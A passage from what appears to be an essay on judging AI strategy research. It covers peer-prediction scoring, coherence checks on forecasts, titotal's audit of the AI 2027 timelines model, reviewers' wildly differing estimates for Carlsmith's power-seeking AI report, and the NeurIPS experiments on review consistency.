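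The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. The top policy was a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. The median estimate was that it would prevent 48,000 deaths that year, fewer than the total of about 65,000 from the forecasters' separate estimates for its three parts. A $20 billion vaccine prize came last, with an estimated effect of zero in 2020. Some of this agreement was easy to reach, because the bundle would almost certainly prevent at least as many deaths as any one of its parts, and a vaccine prize could hardly save many lives by December.

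Later research supports some of the ranking. Karger and colleagues cite studies that also found little benefit from banning only large gatherings or from contact tracing. But the forecasters considered the stay-at-home order the best single measure, and several studies found weak evidence for such orders. Scott Alexander writes in *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that even a perfect match with the best published study would not impress him much, because the forecasters might have found the study and repeated its results, as he had done himself.

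The baseline forecasts were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the median forecast was about 110,000, but the country had already reported nearly 317,000 by the end of September. The median forecaster had given only a 5 per cent chance of more than 300,000 deaths in the whole year. This shows that well-motivated forecasters with excellent records can make a large error together, though it doesn't show that the ranking of policies was wrong.

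Karger and colleagues also asked the forecasters whether they had been honest. Of the 19 who completed the survey, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and seven said they sometimes had not. Those seven estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15 per cent on average, so this kind of gaming was probably a smaller problem than the shared error.

### Why shared errors go unpunished

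Peer scores can't detect an error that everybody shares. In a simple model, each person's forecast is the truth plus a shared error *b* plus a personal error with variance σ². When the organiser compares a forecaster with the average forecast of a large group that shares *b*, *b* cancels out and her average squared error is about σ². Her average squared error against the truth is *b*² + σ².

| | Shared error, in percentage points | Typical personal error | Average squared distance from peers | Average squared distance from the truth |
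|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 8 | 1 | 1 | 65 |
| Panel B | 0 | 4 | 16 | 16 |

Panel A looks far better on peer scores, although its forecasts are much worse. Peer scoring also discourages panel A's members from correcting the mistake. If the true risk is 10 per cent and the others all say 2, a member who works out the right answer and reports it gets a squared error of 64, while a member who says 2 gets zero. Forecasting skill doesn't solve this, because skilled forecasters will also be better at predicting the panel's median, even when it is wrong.

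Keeping the groups apart stops people from picking up errors by talking to each other, but not from the same papers, training or social circle. Reciprocal scoring is therefore most useful where the forecasters' main faults are carelessness and noise. In AI strategy, a funder has at least as much reason to worry about assumptions that a whole community shares as about those faults.

### What the tournament found

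The XPT used a variant of reciprocal scoring for its forecasts beyond 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The organisers could then see whether people who understood others' views had different views.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from all sources. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, compares the median forecasts of the top 20 per cent at predicting others' forecasts with those of everyone in the same group.

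| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best fifth of superforecasters at predicting others (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts (30 for catastrophe, 29 for extinction) | 12% | 3% |
| Best fifth of AI experts at predicting others (5) | 3% | 0.24% |

If skill at predicting people goes with skill at predicting events, these figures are a reason to favour the lower estimates. Hadshar considers this link plausible but says the evidence is insufficient for long-range forecasts. The superforecasters outdid the experts only at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar suggests they may simply know each other's views, because they are a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts.

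The pattern could also arise if people assume that others hold views similar to their own. Suppose the median participant puts a risk at 1 per cent, and everyone's guess about the median falls halfway between that figure and their own estimate. Someone whose own estimate is 21 per cent will guess 11 per cent, which is ten points too high, while someone whose estimate is zero will guess 0.5 per cent, which is half a point too low. Since no estimate can be below zero, only people with high estimates can miss by much. People with low estimates would then tend to get good peer scores even if the high estimates were correct.

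Consistent with this, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people who strongly believed in AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it. They suggest that participants looked for confirming evidence as the prospect of embarrassing feedback grew more distant. Either explanation is a reason to give less weight to worried forecasters' claims about what others think. It is much weaker evidence about the risk itself, especially since the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk.

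The tournament also shows how much scores can depend on the choice of panel. After four months of discussion, experts and superforecasters had not materially changed each other's views. A forecaster paid to match the experts' median for extinction from AI would aim for 3 per cent, and one paid to match the superforecasters' would aim for 0.38 per cent. An organiser who picks one of these panels is in effect choosing which forecast to reward, so publishing a score against each would be more informative.

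### Scoring questions and explanations

Strategy researchers also produce questions and explanations, which ordinary forecasting scores don't cover. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues propose having other forecasters help score these too.

For questions, they propose an evidence ratio. A panel estimates the probability of a long-run outcome *X*, first assuming that an earlier event *A* happens and then assuming that it doesn't. The ratio is

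|mean of *P*(*X* given *A*) − mean of *P*(*X* given not *A*)| / (*ε* + average of the two standard deviations),

where *ε* is presumably a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the panel's average estimate is 20 per cent with the event and 5 per cent without it, and its members' estimates have standard deviations of 6 and 4 points, the ratio is about 15/5 = 3. For the question of whether the Red Sox will win the World Series, it should be close to zero. A separate team of accurate forecasters then tries to predict the panel's answers, which gives the people who wrote the question a reason to expect scrutiny.

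The ratio has two weaknesses. Unlike the value of information, it leaves out how likely the event is, so a question about a very unlikely event can score well, although Karger and colleagues tell teams to avoid such events. The ratio also rises when the panel agrees about what an event would mean, even if the agreement comes from a shared mistake. A question on which worried and sceptical researchers would draw opposite conclusions could get a low score, although a funder might learn a lot from finding out why they disagree.

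Explanations get a score for how much they improve other people's forecasts. If a reader's estimate was *p* before she read the explanation and *q* afterwards, the explanation earns

(*p* − *y*)² − (*q* − *y*)²,

averaged over readers, where *y* is the outcome, 1 or 0 as in the Brier score. An explanation that moves a reader from 40 to 60 per cent earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 if the event happens, and loses 0.20 if it doesn't. A persuasive but misleading writer therefore gets a negative score.

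This is the more promising of the two proposals, because an outcome eventually corrects the readers' opinions. But it works only for intermediate claims, since no outcome can replace *y* when the claim is about a policy's effect on long-run risk. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two teams may agree because they share misconceptions. They also suggest attaching a peer-prediction question to every long-range forecast. They expect peer-scored forecasts to lose accuracy more slowly as the horizon lengthens, partly because feedback arrives sooner, but their graph of this is a projection rather than a result.

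### Forecasting a later evaluation

Scoring forecasters against someone who will know more than they do can reduce the problem of shared error. They can predict what a more careful evaluation will conclude later, rather than what their peers think today. The evaluation then serves as the outcome, so an ordinary proper scoring rule works.

A funder could use forecasters to stretch a small budget for expert review. Suppose it has 200 reports and can afford a thorough review of ten. Forecasters predict the score each report would get. The funder then chooses ten reports by lottery, has them reviewed, and pays the forecasters according to their accuracy on those ten. Because nobody knows in advance which reports the lottery will pick, forecasters have a reason to predict all 200 scores carefully, and the funder gets an estimate for each report.

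These forecasts can track quality better than the reviews they predict. Suppose that true quality accounts for 40 per cent of the variation in an evaluator's scores, her consistent tastes for 20 per cent, and mood and chance for the other 40 per cent. If the three are unrelated, her scores correlate about 0.63 with quality. Forecasters can't predict her mood or chance, but they can predict her average score for each kind of report, and a perfect forecast of that average would correlate about 0.82 with quality. However, the forecasts will also reproduce her tastes, such as a preference for long reports with many equations.

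The evaluator also needs a question that she can answer reliably. If she gives the same report different scores in March and in June, forecasters will waste effort studying her instead of the report. Asking her which of two reports is better, or by how much, removes the effect of any general tendency to score high or low. She would find it much harder to estimate how far a single grant reduced the risk of extinction. If the risk is around 10 per cent and the grant changed it by one part in a million, the noise in any evaluator's estimate will be far larger than the effect.

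Waiting a few years before the evaluation also helps because evidence that arrives in the meantime can expose an error that everyone makes today. For example, a forecaster in 2025 who had to predict superforecasters' views of AI in 2026, rather than their current views, had a reason to consider whether coming benchmark results would surprise the superforecasters.

Astral Codex Ten describes chaining markets to extend this over a long period. Traders in 2095 bet on what will be true in 2100, traders in 2090 bet on the price in the 2095 market, and so on back to the present, so nobody waits more than about five years for payment. If people in each period know at least as much as those before them and are not biased, the best guess at what they will estimate is also the best guess at the truth. A causal claim has no final market to settle the chain, but even a single link can help if the later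 evaluators look for new evidence instead of repeating the earlier forecasts.

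## Judging the argument itself: coherence, transparency and robustness

By checking the argument itself, a careful reader can sometimes find a mistake that peer scores can't reveal because the whole panel shares it. She can check three aspects of soundness as soon as a report appears. An argument is coherent if its claims and probabilities are consistent with each other. It is transparent if a reader can see what each claim is based on, such as a dataset, an interview or the author's guess. It is robust if the conclusion still holds under reasonable changes to the assumptions.

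### Probabilities that cannot all be right

Suppose a report gives these probabilities for the next twenty years and treats accident and misuse as the only possible causes of an AI catastrophe.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| The US and China sign a treaty to halt dangerous AI development | 30% |
| AI catastrophe, if they sign | 5% |
| AI catastrophe, if they do not sign | 15% |
| AI catastrophe through an accident | 8% |
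| AI catastrophe through deliberate misuse | 6% |
| AI catastrophe of either kind | 20% |

Each figure looks plausible alone, but the last one, a total risk of 20 per cent, is impossible given the others. The treaty figures imply a total of 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 15 = 12 per cent, and no probability for the treaty could take it above 15. The two causes give at most 8 + 6 = 14 per cent. The test doesn't show which figure is wrong. The author could lower the total to 12 per cent, which fits everything else, or keep it at 20 and raise the risk without a treaty to about 26, along with the risks from the two causes.

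Someone who bets at incoherent odds can lose money whatever happens. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a forecaster who thinks the Democrats and the Republicans each have a 60 per cent chance of winning the same presidential election. If she buys a ticket on each party for 60 cents apiece, and the winning ticket pays a dollar, she spends $1.20 and gets back at most a dollar.

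Paleka and colleagues measure incoherence by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p* and its opposite probability *q*, the measure is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)),

which is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. Forecasts of 50 and 60 per cent score 0.01. Forecasts of 89 and 1 per cent also miss 100 by ten points, but they score 0.057, because the measure treats errors near 0 and 1 as larger. This suits estimates of catastrophe, where the difference between 1 and 11 per cent usually matters more than the difference between 50 and 60.

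### Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

Even experts can give incoherent forecasts, as *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) points out, and researchers have tried to make use of this. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski and colleagues used several related forecasts from each person and gave less weight in the group's forecast to people whose answers were more incoherent. Such methods often also replace each person's figures with the nearest coherent ones.

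Suppose a forecaster gives an event 70 per cent and its opposite 50. The nearest coherent pair is 60 and 40. With this correction, the total of her two Brier scores falls from 0.34 to 0.32 if the event happens, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it doesn't. The correction therefore improves the total either way, but it can worsen an individual score. If the event happens, her score for the event itself worsens from 0.09 to 0.16.

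Giving more weight to people whose estimates are coherent has improved group forecasts about sports, economics and general knowledge. In the largest test, *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* used nearly half a million estimates on the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. Weighting people by their likely credibility made the combined forecast significantly more accurate than weighting them equally. These methods are attractive for AI strategy because a funder could apply them without anybody's track record. They probably work because incoherence is a sign of haste or confusion, so they may be less useful for comparing researchers who all check that their estimates are consistent.

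Paleka and colleagues looked for the same link in language models. They took 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold Markets and another 1,000 generated from news articles, all with known answers. From these they built sets of logically related questions, and asked each model the questions separately so that it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. They tested eight models from 2024, with different prompting methods. The table shows how strongly failure on some of the ten checks correlated with the forecasters' Brier scores. A positive figure means that less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

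| Check | Forecasting-platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same for a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A and B) fits P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A) is the weighted average of P(A if B) and P(A if not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

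The checks on chains of conditional probabilities did best on both sets of questions. This is encouraging for arguments like Carlsmith's, which multiply conditional premises. But the weighted-average check, which exposed the treaty figures above, was almost useless for telling good models from bad ones. (It did better on the platform questions, at 0.77, with a second measure of incoherence.)

Stronger models tend to do better on all kinds of tasks, which explains part of the correlation. Error rates on MMLU, a test of broad academic knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores, not far below those for the combined checks. With so few models, the exact figures are unreliable.

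In a further experiment, Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked a model related questions and adjusted the answers to fit together better. It became more coherent on the checks it had adjusted for, but not reliably on other checks, and its forecasts did not become reliably more accurate. A forecaster can pass several of the checks by answering 50 per cent to everything. Goodhart's law applies here too, because if a funder required coherent probabilities, strategists could fix their figures in a spreadsheet just before submission. The funder would learn more by asking an author for the related probabilities separately, perhaps weeks apart, and checking whether they still fit.

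### Showing what each claim rests on

Coherence concerns only how the figures relate to one another. To judge whether 5 per cent was a sensible figure, a reader needs to know where it came from. Muehlhauser (2017) set out a standard for showing this in *Reasoning Transparency*, written for Open Philanthropy. His first recommendation is to open with a summary of the key takeaways that links to the supporting material.

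Muehlhauser credits scientific papers with useful features such as methods sections, open data and conflict-of-interest statements, but finds that they often give little indication of how confident the authors are in each claim, and may cite an entire book without a page number. In strategy research, where much of the support is informal, these omissions are probably more serious.

An author could write that AI companies won't be able to protect their models from foreign spies, and cite a 400-page book on espionage. Or she could write that she is about 75 per cent confident of this, mainly because two security engineers told her so, and that she has read only the book's fourth chapter. The second version is much easier to evaluate, because a reader can ask who the engineers were, or decide that two conversations don't justify 75 per cent. But it also looks weaker, so a reviewer who marks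 down admitted guesswork will teach authors to hide it.

US intelligence agencies have turned similar ideas into formal rules. *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets standards for writing and evaluating their analysis. The reference page *Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI)* lists four of them. Analysts should describe how good their sources are, express their uncertainty, separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions, and consider alternative explanations where appropriate. The standards followed inquiries that blamed the agencies for failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons. ODNI's *Objectivity* explains that Congress also required someone to be responsible for keeping analysis objective and independent of political considerations.

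It is unclear whether such standards can measure quality. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, identify three assumptions behind the directive: people can apply the standards consistently, the standards capture the main elements of good reasoning, and good reasoning leads to more accurate judgements. In two experiments, they found practical obstacles to applying the standards reliably. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale issues abound*, notes that little research seems to have examined whether two teams using the official rating scale would reach similar scores.

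In another experiment, fifteen raters used a rubric drawn from the directive to judge 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Despite training, the raters agreed poorly with one another, but scores averaged over groups of raters were much more reliable. A funder who adopts a transparency checklist should therefore have several people complete it for each report. Reliable scores would support only the first of the three assumptions.

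### An audit of the *AI 2027* timelines model

The forecast behind *AI 2027* is a good test of these checks because a critic applied them thoroughly and the forecasters replied in detail. The AI Futures Project published the scenario in April 2025, along with a model of when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". Such a system could do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. In June, a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the model's documentation and roughly 300 lines of code, then published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

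The simpler of the model's two methods extends a trend in time horizons. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, records how long skilled people take to complete various software tasks. A system's 80 per cent time horizon is the length of task that it completes 80 per cent of the time. The model started with a horizon of 15 minutes, which at first took 4.5 months to double. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, while another forecaster on the project estimated a month and a half.

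The dispute was mostly about what happens after the first doubling. The forecasters gave about 45 per cent probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one is shorter by a fraction *α*, then *n* doublings take

*T*(1 − (1 − *α*)ⁿ) / *α*

months. However large *n* becomes, this can't exceed *T*/*α*, which is 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months, wherever it starts. The table applies the formula to several versions, counting a year as 2,000 working hours and leaving out the model's allowance for AI speeding up its own development.

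| Version of the curve | Months until a 10-year horizon |
|---|---|
| Starts at 15 minutes, each doubling 10% shorter | 37 |
| Starts at 15 minutes, each doubling 5% shorter | 51 |
| Starts at 15 minutes, each doubling 15% shorter | 28 |
| Starts at 15 minutes, all doublings equal | 73 |
| Starts at 15 nanoseconds, each doubling 10% shorter | 45 |

Raising the reduction in each successive doubling time from 5 to 15 per cent brings the arrival date forward by almost two years, but the original model included no uncertainty about this figure. By contrast, starting with AI systems sixty billion times less capable would delay the date by only eight months. If every doubling took the same time, that change would add more than thirteen years. A Reddit user who tried the nanosecond start in the full model found that the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

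AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) replies that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the initial doubling time. If doublings get easier as systems become more capable, much weaker systems should start with a much longer doubling time. This seems right and largely answers the nanosecond objection, but the 10 per cent figure still needs its own justification.

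#### Faults in the code and the presentation

titotal also ran the model backwards in time and found an incoherence. The model assumed that AI tools made research about 1.1 times faster in 2025 and, with Lifland's figures, would make it 8.5 times faster once superhuman coders arrived. Extended back to 2022, it gave a speed of about 0.6, as if AI tools had been holding researchers back. The cause turned out to be a bug. The code took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5 as the midpoint, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to do this only for the gain above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. Correcting it made the median arrival date nine months later.

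The second method was meant to start from a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. titotal found that the code instead used dates the forecasters had entered themselves. The curve suggested that AI systems would match the best human score between early 2026 and early 2027, while Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal had thought the write-up left out the entered dates and called this a falsehood, but apologised because they were in a table. Even so, a reader could easily have thought that the data determined the dates.

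The write-up reported a robustness test for that curve, but the test was too narrow. The forecasters assumed that RE-Bench scores would level off at about 2.0, and found that changing this ceiling to 1.75 or 2.25 made little difference. But they were forecasting when scores would reach 1.5, and every ceiling they tried was above that. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never have reached the target. The AI Futures Project replied that some judgement about the ceiling was unavoidable, because a purely statistical fit implied a maximum below scores that people had already achieved.

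The most widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model either. Someone had drawn it separately as a rough illustration, with each doubling 15 per cent shorter than the last instead of 10 per cent. Two of the scenario's authors had cited new results that fell near it as weak evidence for their prediction. While preparing the reply, the AI Futures Project found another error in the graph. It apologised, but argued that the real model predicted slower progress in 2025, so the new results would have looked like stronger support.

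#### What the forecasters changed and what they rejected

The AI Futures Project paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Lifland first replied that the criticisms would not move the overall median much, though he later edited this statement. After corrections prompted by both critics and a few smaller changes, the time-horizon method's median with Lifland's estimates moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. The project also dropped one argument for the superexponential curve, added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuition, and left RE-Bench out of its next model.

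It kept superexponential growth, and now treats the 45 per cent it gave that possibility as too low. One reason is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. The other is that long projects mostly draw on the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so a system that can do a thousand-year task may need little extra skill to do a two-thousand-year one.

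titotal objects that the curve implies implausible jumps. Late in the process, the horizon would go from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks, although computing power, data and staff would hardly change in that time. The infinite-horizon argument, if correct, shows that growth must speed up eventually. It doesn't show that it already has, or that 10 per cent is the right figure. When Lifland compared the difficulty of different doublings by intuition, his answers implied a reduction of about 7 per cent between hours and weeks and about 30 per cent between weeks and years. He couldn't find a better curve that was equally simple, so he kept the same form.

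Early results can't easily show which curve is right. After one year, the curve with equal doublings reaches about 95 minutes and the superexponential curve about 115, which is a small difference for noisy measurements. By spring 2026, one system had reached about three hours. If the measurements are comparable, growth was faster than on either curve, but a constant, shorter doubling time would explain this as well as a shrinking one.

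Other readers disagreed about how much this matters. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. One commenter on titotal's post suggested that the forecast, despite appearances, was mainly evidence of what some well-informed people found plausible. Lifland replied that the modelling had changed his and a colleague's views, but agreed that having so many adjustable figures was a reason for distrust. He had hesitated to add a prominent warning because it might lead some readers to think the forecast was useless, and he admitted that this could be motivated reasoning.

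The audit was possible only because the AI Futures Project had published its code and assumptions. An equally faulty forecast with no published model would have looked better. Checking a model also takes a lot of work. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another reader recalls experimenting with the code earlier and turning off superexponential growth because it looked suspicious, but missing many of the problems titotal found. titotal's critique was almost as long as the write-up it examined and covered only the timelines part of the scenario.

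### Why coherent stories are cheap

Correcting every error would still leave too many possible futures. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the time-horizon data, if one accepts a plausible reason for ignoring some of the points. Five reach Lifland's 10-year threshold, in mid-2026, late 2026, mid-2029, mid-2031 and 2035, and the sixth never does. Two curves with three adjustable parameters each match the past data almost equally well, but by 2030 one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited its own blog.

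The same is true of arguments without curves. A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent and one who puts it at 40 per cent can both have coherent probabilities, explain every source and answer every objection. Checking for coherence can rule out some sets of beliefs, but it doesn't show which of the remaining sets is right.

Adding detail to a prediction can make it more convincing without making it more probable. One report might predict that an AI system will cause a national blackout by 2032. Another might add that the system will be built by a company racing a Chinese rival, and that managers will ignore a warning from their safety team. The second prediction can't be more probable than the first, since every future that fits it also fits the first. Yet many people find it more believable because it supplies a motive and a sequence of events. Psychologists call this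 mistake the conjunction fallacy. If a scenario contains twenty such details, each 90 per cent likely given the earlier ones, the whole scenario has only about a 12 per cent chance of being right.

Scenarios can still be useful, because a recommendation may not depend on most of the details. A reader can cross out the details that don't affect the recommendation and ask how probable the rest is. For example, a recommendation to improve safety reporting inside AI companies depends on the ignored warning but not on the Chinese rival.

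A reader can also check whether a decision holds up under different forecasts, instead of checking the forecast itself. Lifland gives the example of someone considering law school who thinks there is perhaps a 10 per cent chance that AGI will arrive before she graduates. She would regret going if it did but be glad otherwise, so she should probably go. She would make the same decision at 5 or 15 per cent, so she doesn't need to know which forecast is right. titotal recommends plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project agrees, but thinks such plans must also work if AGI comes soon. Lifland points out that someone who spreads the probability of AGI's arrival evenly over the next thousand years is also extremely uncertain, but would plan very differently from someone who gives even a little weight to the short timelines common among AI company staff.

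## Expert review and how far reviewers agree

A funder who can't check an argument herself can ask experts to do it. Journals and grant-makers have done this for decades, so there is good evidence on how often two experts reach the same verdict on the same work. There is much less evidence for AI strategy, but one report has a long public record of reviews.

### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

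In 2021 Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, began collecting reviews of his draft report on power-seeking AI, which put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent. Twelve of the reviews are public. Four came from philosophers (Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace) and six from people who have worked on AI safety, governance or forecasting (Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares). The other two came from a software engineer and an academic computer scientist, both anonymous. An economist who studies AI wrote another review but did not agree to publish it. One reader was surprised that so few of the reviewers were mainstream machine-learning researchers.

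Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, answered a form with twenty questions. Reviewers commented on each part of Carlsmith's argument and gave probabilities for its conclusion and for each of its six premises, assuming the earlier premises were true. Open Philanthropy told them that even rough probabilities were better than words like "plausible". Carlsmith saw the answers by default and replied to many of them, but reviewers could also send comments privately to a staff member.

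The table shows Carlsmith's probabilities and those of the ten reviewers whose answers fit the form, in per cent.

| | Systems feasible | Strong incentives | Safe systems much harder | $1 trillion of damage | Humanity loses power | Loss is a catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
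| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| *Carlsmith* | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |

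Two of the twelve estimates were given as bounds: the computer scientist's overall figure was below 0.001 per cent and Soares's was above 77. If these are treated as exact figures, the highest estimate is almost four million times the lowest, which is Thorstad's. Averaging doesn't help much, because the result depends on the kind of average. The median is just under 3 per cent and the ordinary mean is 17 per cent. The geometric mean, which is the twelfth root of the estimates' product, is about 1 per cent, or 2.7 per cent without Thorstad's estimate.

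### What to make of the spread

The reviewers disagreed much more about the risk than about the report. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares calls the report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned" but considers its 5 per cent estimate of the risk much too low. Aschenbrenner found the report extremely useful but put the risk at a tenth of Carlsmith's figure. A funder could reasonably conclude from these reviews that the report is clear and helps people locate their disagreements, but not that 5 per cent is about right, even though that figure is close to the median.

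Two reviewers can also reach the same overall estimate for opposite reasons. Wallace and the software engineer both said 2 per cent, but Wallace gave a 10 per cent chance that such systems will be feasible by 2070 and a 95 per cent chance that they would then do great damage. The engineer put feasibility at 90 per cent and great damage at 10 per cent. If the funder had asked only for an overall estimate, she would have counted these two reviews as confirming each other.

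The reviewers' figures were not fully independent either, because everyone had seen Carlsmith's. Aschenbrenner adopted three of his six, writing of one, "I'll accept Joe's 40% here". Four of the eleven reviewers who gave a figure for incentives chose exactly 80 per cent, as Carlsmith had. Some may have reached this round number independently, but a funder who wants to know how far experts differ should collect their estimates before showing them the author's.

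Differences in interpretation, by contrast, exaggerate the spread. For the fifth premise, Aschenbrenner mostly counted only a loss of power that would be catastrophic. For the last premise, he then gave a 50 per cent chance that the loss would be a catastrophe, partly because he thought AI systems might have better values than people do. His total may therefore count some of his optimism twice. With Carlsmith's 95 per cent for the last premise, Aschenbrenner's total would have been 1 per cent instead of 0.5.

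The written exchanges are probably more useful than the probability estimates. Aschenbrenner argued that the world already contains powerful agents with bad aims, such as the Chinese government in his view, and that competition keeps them in check. Carlsmith replied that people also compete and keep one another in check, yet chimpanzees have no power relative to people as a whole. Competition among AI systems would protect humanity only if people could still compete with them. Aschenbrenner also named research that could substantially change his mind, such as work on whether many AI systems could deceive people in the same way for years. A funder can use that information even if she ignores the probabilities.

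Reviews also go out of date. In 2021 Aschenbrenner gave a 25 per cent chance that capable planning systems would be feasible by 2070. Three years later, in *Situational Awareness*, he predicted AGI by 2027. The definitions differ, but he had clearly changed his mind about the speed of progress. Carlsmith more than doubled his own overall estimate within thirteen months.

#### The superforecasters' reviews

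Open Philanthropy later paid for a second round, in which the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters to review the same report. They worked alone at first, then questioned each other on a shared platform and updated their forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) that their median for the overall risk was 1 per cent. Their medians for the first three premises were higher than his (80, 90 and 58 per cent), and those for the last three were much lower (25, 5 and 40 per cent). Multiplied together, their medians give 42 per cent for the first three premises, twice Carlsmith's figure, and 0.5 per cent for the last three, compared with his 25 per cent.

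Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat, because the written arguments had not moved him much, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions without a track record, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He accepted that he had to move a little, since higher estimates would have made him more confident. But he was reluctant to defer on the last premise, which he considered mostly a matter of ethics. The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2 per cent, or to 0.5 per cent if his answer to that premise replaces theirs.

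### Sending the same work to two committees

The Carlsmith reviews show how much twelve people differed about one report, but not how often a verdict would change with different reviewers. Measuring that requires many works, each reviewed more than once. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, ran an experiment of this kind in 2014. Its chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, randomly chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and sent each to two independent committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021).

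Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and rejected 101, and they split on the other 43, or 26 per cent. Two committees accepting papers at random, at the conference's usual rate, would have split on about 36 per cent. Each committee accepted only about half the papers that the other accepted, so a different committee would have replaced about half the programme.

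The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23 per cent of them, compared with 35 per cent expected by chance, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). Again, about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the review had been rerun. The analysis also suggested that accepting fewer papers would make the outcome more arbitrary, so strategy funders who support only a few proposals may face the same problem.

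Reviewers agree more often about weak work than about strong work, but much of this gap is expected by chance when most submissions are rejected. The gap is therefore weak support for the common conclusion that reviewers recognise bad work better than good work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81 to 82 per cent of the weaker applications but only 33 to 35 per cent of the best. In the 2014 experiment, each committee rejected about 82 per cent of the papers that the other rejected, but random choice would have given about 74 per cent, because each committee rejected that share of all papers. The committees agreed on about 51 per cent of acceptances, compared with 26 per cent expected by chance.

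Citations provide better evidence for the same conclusion. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between the scores of the 414 accepted papers and their citation counts (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, higher scores did go with more citations. Citations measure influence more than soundness, but the result suggests a funder should use reviews to exclude the weakest proposals rather than to rank the strongest.

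### Agreement on grant proposals

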